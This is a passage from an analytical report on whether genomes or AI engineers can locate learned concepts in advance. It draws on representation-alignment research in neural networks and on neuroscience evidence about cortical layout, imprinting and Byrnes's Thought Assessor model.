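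Adding more features does not seem to solve the problem. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, a related tool, on a layer of the language model Gemma 3 4B. Only about 22,000 of one transcoder's million features recurred across seeds. In most configurations tested, more than half of the recurring features were the network's own units.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained an autoencoder on one Pythia-70m model and applied it to the activations of others that had started from different seeds. In most layers, its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average. McCann then ran the same text through two models and computed the rotation that best turned one set of activations into the other. With this rotation applied, the autoencoder's reconstructions captured 85–99% of the variation. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable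 from random ones, as one would expect from claim A if the residual stream has no preferred axes.

McCann is an independent researcher, his models are small, and one of his results is hard to reconcile with the rest. Autoencoders trained on different models had features that matched with an average cosine above 0.9. If the models differed by a random rotation, the best match among 4,096 features in 512 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.16. The autoencoders may have started from the same random values and kept some of them, in which case this agreement, too, would come from the tool rather than the models. The rotation also worked less well for single features than for the activity as a whole. When McCann ran one autoencoder on both models, the rotation raised the average correlation between a feature's activity in the two models from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending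 on the layer. An engineer therefore can't assume that a rotation that aligns most of the activity will also align a particular concept.

### Locating a concept by its distances from others

A relative address gives a concept's distances from other concepts instead of its position in the network. In a simple example, two networks have two units each, and the second is a rotated version of the first. The engineer has found the directions for "green" and "rough" in both networks by showing them green patches and rough textures. She uses these directions as anchors. She has found "tree" only in network 1.

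| Concept | Direction in network 1 | Direction in network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| green | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| rough | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| tree | (0.8, 0.6) | (*p*, *q*), unknown |

All the directions have length 1, so she can use cosines to say how close they are. In network 1 the cosine between tree and green is 0.8, and the cosine between tree and rough is 0.6. If the same relations hold in network 2, then

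0.6*p* + 0.8*q* = 0.8

−0.8*p* + 0.6*q* = 0.6

and the only solution is *p* = 0, *q* = 1. The tree direction in network 2 is (0, 1), which in network 1 is the direction for "rough". Had she copied the old address (0.8, 0.6) into network 2, its cosine with the true tree direction would have been 0.6, and its cosine with green 0.96. She would have built an AI that values green walls.

The engineer can also use the anchors to find the rotation. Green has moved from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), a turn of about 53 degrees, and the same turn takes tree to (0, 1). One anchor is not enough, because network 2 might also be a mirror image, which would put tree at (0.96, 0.28), where its cosine with green is still 0.8. In 4,096 dimensions, she would need 4,096 independent anchors to locate an arbitrary direction. Fewer are enough if the concepts she cares about lie in a smaller subspace that the anchors span,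 but any part of the tree direction at right angles to all the anchors stays unknown.

Sometimes the distances are enough without anchors. Suppose she finds three unlabelled directions in network 2, and the cosines between them are 0, 0.6 and 0.8. Two of the directions are at right angles, so they must be green and rough, and the third is tree. She can tell green from rough because green is closer to tree. If both were equally close to tree, swapping them wouldn't change any of the distances, and she would need an anchor to tell them apart.

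A commenter on Turner's post proposed that the genome uses relative addresses. On this view, the genome encodes where low-level concepts such as "something hot is touching my elbow" will form and how far apart concepts will be. The distances would determine the whole arrangement "up to rotation", and the low-level concepts would fix the rotation. The commenter mentioned Codenames, a game in which players guess which words a teammate associates with a clue, as a sign that people share such distances. The commenter also recognized that symmetry poses a problem, since the concepts of man and woman might have similar enough relations to other concepts to be switched.

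This proposal challenges claim B but not claim A, because it doesn't specify where the target concept will be. It requires anchors in predictable places, distances between concepts that are nearly the same in every brain, and a circuit that can compute a location from the anchors and distances. Turner replied that his argument about people born blind, which this report covers with the evidence on the cortex, rules the idea out. The commenter was not convinced. Experiments on artificial networks can at least test whether the distances between concepts are similar enough across learners.

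### Methods that line up whole networks

Machine learning researchers have developed several ways to line up separately trained networks, and these differ in how much one must already have.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, reorder one network's units to match another's as closely as possible, so that they can merge the two by averaging their connection strengths. The three-unit network from the discussion of symmetry shows why the order matters. Averaging its connection strengths with those of its own reordered copy gives the rows (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1) in *W*₁, and (0.5, 1.5, 3) in *W*₂. For the input (1, 3), the network and its copy each output 16, but their average outputs 9.5. Putting the units back in the same order first makes the average identical to the original network. *Git Re-Basin* reports that after such matching, two separately trained image networks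 could be merged with no loss of performance on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

The method needs two trained networks with the same architecture. An engineer who had found the tree unit in one could then follow the matching to its counterpart in the other. But the results for single units show that some have no counterpart, so a successful merger shows only that the matching is good enough for the network as a whole. Ainsworth and colleagues also describe a case in which no reordering makes two good solutions compatible. Their procedure for merging more than two networks matches each one to an average of the others, and *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may itself work badly.

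*Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) works with directions and does not need the networks to have the same architecture. The method replaces a network's internal representation *x* of an input by its cosines with *K* anchors, as *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) sets out:

*r* = [cos(*x*, *a*₁), cos(*x*, *a*₂), …, cos(*x*, *a*ₖ)], with *k* = *K*

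In the small example above, with green and rough as anchors, this turns tree into (0.8, 0.6) in both networks. Because the new representations agree, one can connect the first part of one network to the last part of another without further training, provided the last part was trained with relative representations as input. The method needs anchor inputs that both networks can process, such as the same photographs, or the same sentences in two languages. How well it works depends on the choice of anchors.

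*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, a method that translates between text encoders without matching inputs. A text encoder is a network that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Vec2vec takes a collection of embeddings from each encoder, without information about which ones belong to the same text, and learns a translation from the shapes of the two collections. In one test, the translated embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 with the correct ones, and the correct text was the closest match among 8,192 candidates 99% of the time. Without translation, the correct text ranked about 4,169th on average, roughly what guessing would achieve.

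This is the best evidence that distances can be informative enough on their own. The test was fairly easy, though, because both collections came from the same source of questions and answers, and encoders are trained for similar purposes. The method also needs many embeddings from the second network, so it can only start once that network exists. It translates the embeddings of whole texts. To find "tree" in the second network, someone would still have to know where it is in the first.

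### Do all learners arrive at the same concepts?

The methods above assume that the second network has the concept. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different learners of the same world arrive at much the same concepts, because those concepts summarise well how the world works. Turner assumed something like this when he granted that the AI would learn a reasonably human-like concept of a tree. If the hypothesis is false, a search for the human concept may fail because the network doesn't have it.

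*Natural Latents* (2025) takes the success of merging networks, among other things, as evidence that concepts largely converge in practice, but notes that there was no mathematical guarantee of this. It gives conditions under which one agent's latent variables (the hidden quantities it uses to explain what it observes) must be a function of another agent's, and shows that the result holds approximately when the conditions do. When the conditions hold, a translation exists, but the result doesn't supply it or establish whether a particular network's concept of a tree meets the conditions.

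The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024, is easier to test. It says that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures with captions, gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and compared the results. One of their measures is the overlap between nearest neighbours:

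overlap = average over all items *i* of |*N*₁(*i*) ∩ *N*₂(*i*)| / *k*

*N*₁(*i*) is the set of the *k* items closest to item *i* in the first network, and *N*₂(*i*) is the same for the second. With *k* = 10, if four of the ten items nearest to a picture of an oak in the vision model are also among the ten nearest to its caption in the language model, that item scores 0.4. Unrelated networks would average 10/1,023, or about 0.01. The better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models.

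Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of this trend came from the measurements. Larger models have more dimensions, which raises some similarity scores even when there is no relation between the models. They also have more layers, and researchers who report the best-matching pair of layers give larger models more chances of a lucky match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that the captions no longer belonged to the pictures, and recomputed the scores many times. If *t* is the level that shuffled scores rarely exceed, a raw score *s* with a maximum of 1 becomes

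calibrated score = (*s* − *t*) / (1 − *t*), or 0 if *s* is below *t*

After this correction, the correlation between the language model's capability and a widely used measure that compares the whole arrangement of items fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between capability and the overlap of neighbours stayed near 0.85. As capability increased, the models became more similar in which items were close to each other, but not in the distances between them.

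You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that this comparison varied two things at once, because the neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the other measures are global and depend on them. They added a global measure that ignores exact distances. It connects all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of links, then counts the links that two models share. The trend survived with this measure too, but it weakened when they also required the lengths of the shared links to agree, and more so as the requirement got stricter. So the models seem to be similar in which items they relate to each other, both nearby and across the whole collection, and much less similar in how far apart they place them.

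This counts against the commenter's version of a relative address, which relies on distances known in advance. A looser version might still work, in which one looks for the concept whose neighbours are leaf, trunk and forest. Comparing vision with language is also a harsh test, since two networks with the same kind of input, or two people with the same senses, should agree more closely.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that vision and language models share fewer of an item's ten nearest neighbours as more items are added, because the neighbours get closer and the models have to agree on finer distinctions. The overlap between models of the same kind is much more stable. On ImageNet, vision and language models agreed almost as well as two models of the same kind about which class a picture belonged with, but not about the finer order within a class. A search that relied on this agreement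 might find trees in general but confuse one kind of tree with another.

The same work finds that the trend levels off for recent language models, whereas *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that it continues if the captions are clean and informative enough. Both find that models of different kinds are substantially less similar to each other than models of the same kind. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) suggests treating the question as one of degree. It treats each measure as a test that a pair of models can pass or fail, and uses the set of tests they pass to describe what they share.

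### What a search can rely on

None of these results helps anyone name a concept's location before training. Every method requires inspecting the new network to work out the matching or rotation, which would be unnecessary if the tree concept were always in the same place. Claim A therefore holds, apart from the modest help that a unit's depth provides.

Claim B is harder to defend. Before training the second network, the engineer could write a rule that shows both networks the same thousand photographs, computes their cosines with the anchors, and returns the direction in the second network that best matches the tree concept in the first. If the networks have similar architectures and training data, the evidence gives her good reason to expect the rule to return a direction close to the right one. Turner's statement that such an algorithm probably can't be written therefore looks too strong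 when the engineer has an earlier network to consult.

The rule's reliability is less certain. Most of the experiments give one score for a whole collection of pictures or texts, and McCann's individual features matched much less closely than the total activity did. An average success rate would provide little assurance if an AI's goal depended on the result. The earlier network must also contain the concept, and a much more capable AI might make finer distinctions than its predecessor.

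Unlike this engineer, the genome has no way to compare how a child's brain and an earlier brain respond to the same photographs. Natural selection could in principle have stored facts about how concepts are usually related, but the brain would still need a circuit that finds the anchors and uses those facts. The experiments on artificial networks do not show that the brain has such a circuit.

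## Whether the cortex starts out random

Claim A holds for artificial networks because designers start them from random connection strengths and train interchangeable units the same way. The cortex had no designer, and it may not meet these conditions. Turner's comparison between the genome and the engineer therefore depends on how closely a newborn's cortex resembles an untrained network, which is a question for neuroscience.

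### Learning from scratch is not a blank slate

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second part of his series, Byrnes says that a part of the brain learns from scratch if its outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning during the animal's lifetime. An untrained network and an empty flash drive both fit this definition. Byrnes compares the cortex to a memory system, which is very useful once it has something to recall, but not at birth.

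Under this definition, a cortex that learns from scratch can still have innate learning rules, rules for computing its outputs, large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each region learns and at what age. Byrnes says that even a cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 different parts would qualify, as long as none of them came with useful content. Learning can also produce behaviour that we would rightly call innate. In his made-up example, a bird's brainstem can judge whether a song is good but doesn't contain instructions for singing one, and a learning system works out how to sing it by trial and error.

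Byrnes thinks his Learning Subsystem, mainly the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, makes up over 90% of the brain by volume. He is quite confident that these parts learn from scratch but unsure how many neuroscientists agree, because few of them discuss the question in these terms. He counts the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a supporter, at least for the cortex. He expects opposition from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think evolution gave the mind specialised modules. People who speak of "evolutionary pretraining" also disagree with him, because they think the cortex can do useful things before it has learned anything.

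Turner is right that his conclusion doesn't require learning from scratch, because a cortex born with a few crude visual detectors would still have no concept of death. It is less clear that learning from scratch is sufficient for the conclusion, as he assumes, because a cortex with no concepts at birth could still have inherited wiring that makes it predictable where they will form. For example, if that wiring brings signals from the eyes to one region and signals from the ears to another, visual concepts will form in a predictable region.

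The symmetry argument for artificial networks is consistent with this, because it applies only to interchangeable units. Two neighbouring cortical neurons of the same type may well be interchangeable, but a neuron in visual cortex and one in auditory cortex are not, because their inputs differ. So we need to know how finely the inherited wiring divides up the cortex, and whether the wiring is random within each division.

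### Random wiring in the fruit fly

The most detailed evidence of random wiring comes from the fruit fly's mushroom body, a brain centre where the fly learns what smells mean. Byrnes thinks it shares an evolutionary origin with the human cortex. Flies make a good test because their genes can evidently wire single cells. Warth Pérez Arias, Frosch and colleagues (2020) explain in *Stochastic and Arbitrarily Generated Input Patterns to the Mushroom Bodies* that many insect neurons have individual genetic identities, so researchers can find the same neuron in different animals. The inputs to the mushroom body are an exception and vary greatly between individuals.

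About 50 types of neuron bring smell signals to about 2,000 Kenyon cells, the mushroom body's own neurons, according to *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body*. Researchers traced the inputs of 200 Kenyon cells and found that each received a different and apparently random combination of types, with no pattern by smell, anatomy or developmental origin. Even genetically identical flies differ in this wiring.

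Suppose each Kenyon cell draws on six of the 50 types. There are about 16 million ways to choose six and only 2,000 cells, so the chance that a given fly has a cell with one particular combination is about 1 in 8,000. A genetic rule for connecting a reaction to that cell would have the same problem as the engineer's note of "unit 512", and most flies wouldn't have the cell at all.

The wiring is not completely random, though. In *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022) mapped the connections with an electron microscope. Input types that respond mostly to food smells connected to the same Kenyon cells more often than chance would predict. Their fibres tend to branch close together, so nearby Kenyon cells are more likely to connect to them. In a simulation, the real wiring distinguished smells less well than random wiring did, except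 when all the signals came through these food-related inputs.

The mushroom body also receives visual signals. A map of the whole fly brain contains 7,851 neurons that carry signals out of the visual system. *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body* finds that only 469 of them supply the visual Kenyon cells, directly or indirectly. The choice of those 469 seems fairly fixed, but which Kenyon cell receives which input is random.

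Byrnes believes that the human brain also has locally random wiring. The cerebellum alone contains about 50 billion neurons called granule cells, and he finds it hard to imagine that a genome of less than one gigabyte specifies every connection to them. He argues that if such a layer is random, the brain has to learn how to use the layer's outputs.

This last step is too strong. Mittal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses*, studied the output neurons that collect signals from the Kenyon cells. Individual Kenyon cells respond differently from fly to fly, but the output neurons respond similarly across flies even without learning, because each one adds up signals from many Kenyon cells.

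A simplified calculation shows why adding up helps. Suppose each of 2,000 Kenyon cells independently has a 10% chance of responding to a certain smell. Any particular cell then responds in only about one fly in ten. But the number of responding cells averages 200, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 13, so a neuron that counts them gets nearly the same total in every fly. Like the average over a whole layer of an artificial network, this count can distinguish a smell that excites many cells from one that excites few, but not two smells that excite equal numbers. Genes can therefore use a random layer without any addresses, but only for coarse information.

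### Why an area forms where it does

In experiments on ferrets, researchers rerouted signals from the eyes to the part of the thalamus that normally relays hearing. The auditory cortex then took on many of the functional properties of visual cortex. This fits the hypothesis of cortical uniformity, which holds that every part of the cortex runs a broadly similar algorithm. Byrnes accepts this hypothesis and uses it to argue for learning from scratch. If the same algorithm handles vision in one place and language in another, he reasons, the difference must come from what each place has learned.

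The genome could still assign places in the cortex, although the ferret experiments are sometimes taken to show that it can't. Function moved in the ferrets because the input moved, and genes largely determine where the input goes in an animal that hasn't had surgery. This would explain why adults have dozens of specialised cortical regions in roughly the same positions. One of them is the fusiform face area, a small patch near the base of the skull that responds much more strongly to faces than to other objects. Its location varies relatively little across adults, according to *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*.

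The face area could come from an innate template, because faces have mattered throughout evolution. But the genome can hardly contain a concept of letters, because people have been writing for only a few thousand years and many never learned to read. Readers still develop a visual word form area in a characteristic place. This patch on the underside of the brain's left side responds more to words than to faces, objects or unfamiliar scripts.

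Neuroscientists at MIT studied how this place develops by scanning 14 children at age five, before they could read, and again at age eight. At eight, every child had a word area. At five, the same patch had not distinguished letters from faces or from made-up letters, although the face area already responded to faces. The same method did detect a response to letters in eight other children who could already read at five, so the response was probably absent in the non-readers, not just undetected.

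Eleven of the non-readers also had usable scans, taken at age five, of the long-range connections in their brains. The researchers trained a statistical model on ten of these children to use each point's connections at age five to predict how strongly it would respond to words at age eight. They tested the model on the eleventh, and repeated this so that each child was the test case once. For comparison, they made predictions from other children's responses at the same location. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and actual patterns, after a standard transformation that barely changes values this small.

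| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the child's responses at eight |
|---|---|
| The child's own connections at five | 0.47 |
| Average responses of the other children at eight | 0.26 |
| Responses of one other child at eight | 0.25 |

The scans are noisy, so no prediction could be perfect. Half of a child's own data at eight predicted the other half with a score of 0.69, while predictions from connections scored 0.46 when tested on the same amount of data. The word area that the model predicted overlapped with the real one by 64%, and its points lay on average 1.3 millimetres from the nearest point of the real area. This average makes the prediction look more accurate than it was, because any point inside the real area counts as zero.

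The average of the other children is the closest thing here to a fixed address, since it gives every child the same coordinates. It has some predictive value, but much less than the child's own connections. A rule like "the patch with these connections" is closer to a search procedure, and it adapts to each brain. For whole regions, the study supports a weakened form of claim A and counts against claim B. It also shows that a region's location can be predictable even though everything the region will represent has to be learned from scratch.

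Eleven children is a small sample, and a five-year-old's connections may already reflect years of hearing speech, so newborns are a better test. *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area* compared scans of 40 newborns and 40 adults (sample sizes as reported by Language Magazine). At birth, activity in the future word area already correlated with different regions than activity in neighbouring areas did. The differences at age five therefore probably did not all come from hearing language.

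### What newborns and infants have

Other scans of newborns suggest that the layout of the visual cortex is in place very early. *Development of visual cortex in human neonates* reports on 73 babies scanned within a day of birth. Activity in a region on one side of the brain had an average correlation of 0.29 with activity in the matching region on the other side, compared with 0.19 for adjacent regions and 0.04 for distant ones. If the tissue were undifferentiated, we would not expect matching regions to be more strongly correlated. *White matter connections of human ventral temporal cortex* (Kubota, Yan and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that, from birth, the connections of this part of the cortex follow its later division into categories.

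These studies are about connections and shared activity; the most striking evidence about concepts comes from slightly older babies. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) studied two-month-olds who looked at pictures of 12 kinds of things, including cats, rubber ducks and trees. According to Trinity College Dublin's *I see a rubber duck*, the team recruited 130 infants and kept them looking for 15 to 20 minutes. The researchers could predict from a baby's brain activity which kind of thing the baby was seeing. The patterns resembled those of adults, and the resemblance increased by nine months.

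A two-month-old therefore has brain activity that distinguishes trees from cats, though this is much less than Turner's engineer wanted. A full concept of a tree also has to respond to the word "tree" and to a tree that is out of sight. The result also doesn't show that babies are born with the categories. Byrnes calculates that a three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds to learn from, and a baby may start learning in the womb. Turner later added to his post a similar argument from the 1950s about chicks. Konrad Lorenz attributed their pecking to innate forces, but Daniel Lehrman pointed to research that traced it to movements of the embryo inside the egg.

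Researchers disagree about when responses to faces appear. Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2024) conclude from scans of 65 infants between 2.6 and 9.6 months old that face-selective responses emerge early in infancy (*Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*). *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* used electrodes on the scalp and found responses to faces only after four months. The methods may explain the difference, since the electrodes pick up activity from outside the skull and might miss a small patch. Earlier research reviewed in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* found that face-selective neurons in monkeys are not robustly tuned until about a year after birth.

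Even a response to faces on the first day of life would not prove that the baby had inherited a concept of a face. The same paper describes artificial networks with random connection strengths in which some units respond selectively to faces before any training. With enough random combinations, a few will happen to match faces. Turner's premise that an untrained network contains no concepts therefore needs a slight correction, but these units still have no address known in advance, because chance determines which ones they are.

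Babies' behavior supports learning from scratch more directly than the responses of their visual cortex do. Byrnes cites a 2023 article by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes control only gradually, over the first year and beyond. Much of what newborns do would then come from the brainstem. But Byrnes warns that experiments on newborns are hard to interpret. Two respected books state as fact that newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, but babies also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music.

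### People who have never seen

In an appendix to his post, Turner considers the possibility that the cortex has a regular layout, with edge detectors forming in the primary visual cortex, shape detectors in some other usual place, and the concept of a person in a reliable position relative to both. A circuit could then check that relative position to detect thoughts about people. Such a position would be the biological counterpart of the relative addresses that researchers use to compare artificial networks.

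Turner rejects this idea because of people who have been blind from birth. He says their functional areas develop so differently that the concept of a person will be in a very different relative position. The circuit would then read from the wrong place, and blind people would lose whatever concern for others it normally produces. But blind people do care about others. Turner concludes that either the circuit isn't an important cause of their caring, and so doesn't explain what he wanted to explain, or it doesn't exist. He thinks it doesn't exist.

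The commenter who had proposed relative addresses objected that neuroscientists know little about how a brain's physical layout relates to the algorithm it runs, so the differences in blind people might not affect the concept of a person or the process that checks for it. Also, if blind people come to care about others without the circuit, that shows only that the circuit isn't necessary. Sighted people could still have it, because there may be more than one way of coming to care about people.

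The premise about blind people's brains looks wrong for areas that respond to categories such as faces. In *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex* (2017), 14 people who were blind from birth lay in a scanner and listened to sounds related to faces (such as laughter and chewing), bodies, scenes and objects. Twenty sighted people heard the sounds and also saw pictures from the same four categories. The patterns of activity in the blind participants' ventral temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, predicted which category of picture a sighted person was looking at. This was also true of participants born without eyes, whose brains had never received any signal from light.

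Ratan Murty, Teng and colleagues (2020), in *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity*, used touch instead of sound. They gave 15 people blind since birth 3D-printed faces, hands, chairs and mazes to handle. Touching the faces activated the same area as in sighted people, about as strongly as when sighted people handled the models. The area did not respond more to curved shapes than to cubes, so roundness does not explain its response to faces.

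The team also trained a model to predict the location of the face response from how activity in each place correlated with activity elsewhere in the brain. The model worked on blind people when trained on sighted people, and vice versa. In MIT News' *Face-specific brain area responds to faces even in people born blind*, senior author Nancy Kanwisher says that connections present at birth are "perhaps playing a causal role". This agrees with the findings on reading. *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution* (Arbel, Heimler and Amedi, 2022) also supports this. In that study, people blind from birth were trained to recognise faces using a device that turns images into sound, and their fusiform gyrus, where the face area lies, came to respond more strongly to those faces than to other images.

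A short period of blindness early in life has a similar result. Mattioni, Rezk and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of a transient neonatal visual deprivation*, studied people who were born with cataracts and later gained sight. Their early visual cortex, which handles simple features such as edges, never fully recovered, but the later regions still distinguished categories normally. If the layout of the later regions depended on the early stages developing properly, as Turner's account of edges, shapes and people might suggest, we would expect both to be impaired.

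Turner is right that blindness changes the cortex a good deal. In people born blind, the visual cortex responds more to Braille and to the location of sounds than it does in sighted people, and its long-range connections differ. *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* compares blind adults, sighted adults and newborns, and attributes changes in these connections to vision as well as to blindness.

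The most serious evidence for his view concerns language. In sighted people, faces and written words activate separate parts of the ventral cortex. *Visual experience contributes to separation of face and language responses* examines whether people born blind also have this separation and, according to its title, vision contributes to it. *Visual experience is necessary for dissociation of responses to faces versus language*, a conference talk on 11 blind and 15 sighted people, makes the stronger claim that the separation does not develop without vision.

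If this is right, the face area of a blind person is in the usual place but also responds to language. Contrary to Turner's argument, a genetically specified circuit that monitored the whole area would find it, but the circuit would also react whenever the person used language. This would make it unreliable in blind people, though not useless.

Even a perfect face area would not contain someone's whole concept of a person. The face area responds to something about faces that sight, touch and sound can all convey, which is more abstract than a pattern of light on the retina. But people can think about a friend without picturing a face. The studies of blindness show that the large-scale layout survives without vision, but they don't locate the concept that Turner's circuit would have to detect.

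### A centimetre of cortex

A predictable region is much larger than an address in the sense of claim A. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons. The scans of children learning to read divided the brain into cubes two millimetres wide, so each measurement averages over a few hundred thousand neurons. A region of cortex a centimetre across and two or three millimetres thick contains several million neurons.

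Suppose the region has five million neurons, and 1,000 of them carry the concept that a circuit is meant to detect. If the cortex has 16 billion neurons, knowing the region raises the chance that a connection reaches one of these 1,000 from roughly 1 in 16 million to 1 in 5,000. This improvement is comparable to knowing the right layer of an artificial network, but 4,999 out of 5,000 connections still reach the wrong cells.

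Byrnes makes the same distinction in *Two subsystems*, the third part of his series, with a much simpler example than death. To a mouse, an expanding dark shape overhead often means that a bird is attacking. The mouse's visual cortex may well learn this pattern in a predictable region. But Byrnes argues that the genome cannot connect the pattern to an escape response, because nothing determines in advance exactly which neurons will store it. Mice instead have a separate detector in the brainstem that needs no learning.

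A circuit that adds up the activity of a whole region, as the fly's output neurons do with their Kenyon cells, doesn't need to pick out individual cells. This could work for faces, because a large share of the neurons in the face area respond to them. Genes could connect the whole area to a reward circuit and so give it a rough signal that a face was present. The regions with predictable places in these studies deal with faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written words. No such region is known for thoughts of death, and if the cells that carry those thoughts are scattered among millions that do other things, the total activity of those millions is a poor indicator of whether a person is thinking about dying.

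## How genes could reach learned concepts without an address

If genes can predict a concept's location only to within a large region, they need some other way to reach it, if they reach it at all. In an appendix to *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner sets out the possibilities as a trilemma. At least one of these statements, he argues, must be true:

1. Information inaccessibility has a solution that AI designers could use too, and the genome found it.
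2. The genome has a solution that AI designers cannot copy.
3. The genome cannot directly address the vast majority of interesting human thoughts, concepts and mental properties.

Turner believes the genome cannot address most concepts. He thinks this would be enormous news for AI alignment, and that it would also be enormous news if the genome had solved the problem in a way designers could copy. If he is right that it cannot, evolution must shape values by some indirect route, since people still reliably come to love their families. His collaborator Quintin Pope expects that AI designers will be able to use similar methods, and would be surprised if the genome had found a way to address the concepts themselves.

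The trilemma covers every case because the genome either reaches most such concepts or doesn't, and if it does, designers either can copy the method or can't. But the last statement, that the genome doesn't reach them, is only about the vast majority of concepts, so it would still be true if genes reached a dozen. One commenter on Turner's post thought that genes reach some concepts by methods we could copy and fail to reach many others. The commenter estimated that rough proxies could give genes access to about half of the items on Turner's list, including power, family, status and being scammed.

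### What a detector would have to detect

A circuit that detected sunk costs would have to fire both when someone keeps repairing an old car because the last repair was expensive and when a general refuses to give up a siege, though the two situations look and sound nothing alike. A circuit for family would have to fire at the thought of a brother who lives abroad. A circuit for higher status might have to respond to a judge in one society and a skilled hunter in another.

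Turner's list includes both concepts, such as family and status, and habits of reasoning. The habits include sunk-cost reasoning, treating a means as an end, and the framing effect, in which the wording of a choice changes what people choose. The same commenter doubted that such habits need a detector and suggested that they come from the shortcuts any mind with limited computing power has to take. Turner replied that limited computing power is compatible with a huge range of behaviour, so it does not explain why people have these biases and not others. Pope expects the explanation to lie in how human learning works.

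On all of these views, genes don't need to specify a sunk-cost detector. Family, status and being cheated are harder to explain, because something does seem to connect each of these learned concepts to a particular feeling.

### A readout that genes wire at one end

Byrnes's solution is a circuit he calls a Thought Assessor. Its output goes to a fixed, known place in the Steering Subsystem, and its inputs come from large parts of the world model. Each Thought Assessor learns to predict a particular signal in the Steering Subsystem, such as the one for crying or for fleeing a predator. According to Asterisk, inputs that help the prediction keep their connections, while the others' connections weaken. Byrnes expects to find Thought Assessors mainly in the extended striatum, and there may be hundreds or thousands of them.

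In the simplest mathematical version, the readout adds up the activations *a*₁ to *a*ₙ of the patterns in the world model, each with a weight *v*:

*m* = *v*₁*a*₁ + *v*₂*a*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*a*ₙ

Whenever the Steering Subsystem supplies the correct answer *t*, every weight changes by

change in *v*ⱼ = η(*t* − *m*)*a*ⱼ

where η is the learning rate. If the readout was too low, the weights of all the patterns active at that moment go up. The rule doesn't mention any particular *j*, so it works wherever the patterns happen to form.

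Byrnes applies the idea to filial imprinting in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. A gosling will follow a conspicuous object that it saw between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. In nature this is almost always its mother, but goslings separated from her have followed other animals, boots and boxes. Byrnes hasn't read the imprinting literature deeply and offers his account only as a plausible design:

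- Genes build a crude detector for mother-like objects in the optic tectum, an image processor in the bird's Steering Subsystem. They also build a Thought Assessor for "mother", with inputs mainly from vision.
- During the critical period, the detector sends a training signal whenever it picks up something roughly mother-like. The Thought Assessor then adjusts its connections so that whatever the gosling is seeing produces a high output.
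- After the critical period, the Steering Subsystem reports an error of zero, whatever happens, so the connections stay as they are.
- From then on, the output rises with the resemblance between what the gosling sees and what it learned. The Steering Subsystem can use this output to reward the gosling for staying close to the object, looking at it and planning to get near it.

The readout's accuracy depends on what the gosling experiences during those three hours. Suppose its world model has only three patterns, for its mother, grass and daylight, each with an activation of 1 or 0. If the gosling always sees its mother on grass in daylight, and the weights start at zero, the rule gives each pattern a weight of 1/3. A sunny lawn without the mother then still produces an output of 2/3. But if the gosling also spends time on the lawn while she is away, and the rule treats the detector's silence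 as the answer 0, the weight for the mother settles at 1 and the other two settle at 0, so the readout responds only to her.

A trained Thought Assessor draws on more of the world model than the innate detector does, so it can pick out one particular goose, while the detector can't tell a goose from a boot. But the Thought Assessor still responds mostly to an appearance, because genes have connected it to vision. With broader inputs, it could also respond to a mother the gosling only hears or remembers, provided that some of the same patterns are active. Freezing the connections creates another weakness. The world model keeps learning, so the pattern for the mother may later change so much that the old weights no longer fit it.

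A Thought Assessor is a search procedure in the sense of claim B, because its learning rule exists before the concept does, specifies no location, and identifies the concept by when it is active. If Byrnes is right, claim B is false for any concept that a crude innate detector can label well enough during development. The dispute is then about how many concepts such detectors can label.

In Byrnes's next example, fear of strangers, the training never stops. Small children are often happy to see adults they know and afraid of adults they don't, especially if a stranger picks them up. He assumes that the brainstem detects adults by innate cues of sight, sound and smell, and that these cues trigger fear by default. But if the Thought Assessors predict safety, the brainstem uses their prediction instead.

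When a child first meets an adult stranger, the Thought Assessors predict nothing. The child is scared, and the Thought Assessors learn to predict fear. If the stranger stays, plays and does no harm, the fear fades and they learn to predict calm instead, so the child is relaxed at the next meeting. Genes supply the cues for recognizing an adult and the fear response, and the child learns which adults are safe. Byrnes doesn't insist that this is how it happens in humans.

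### Borrowing a signal from someone else's feelings

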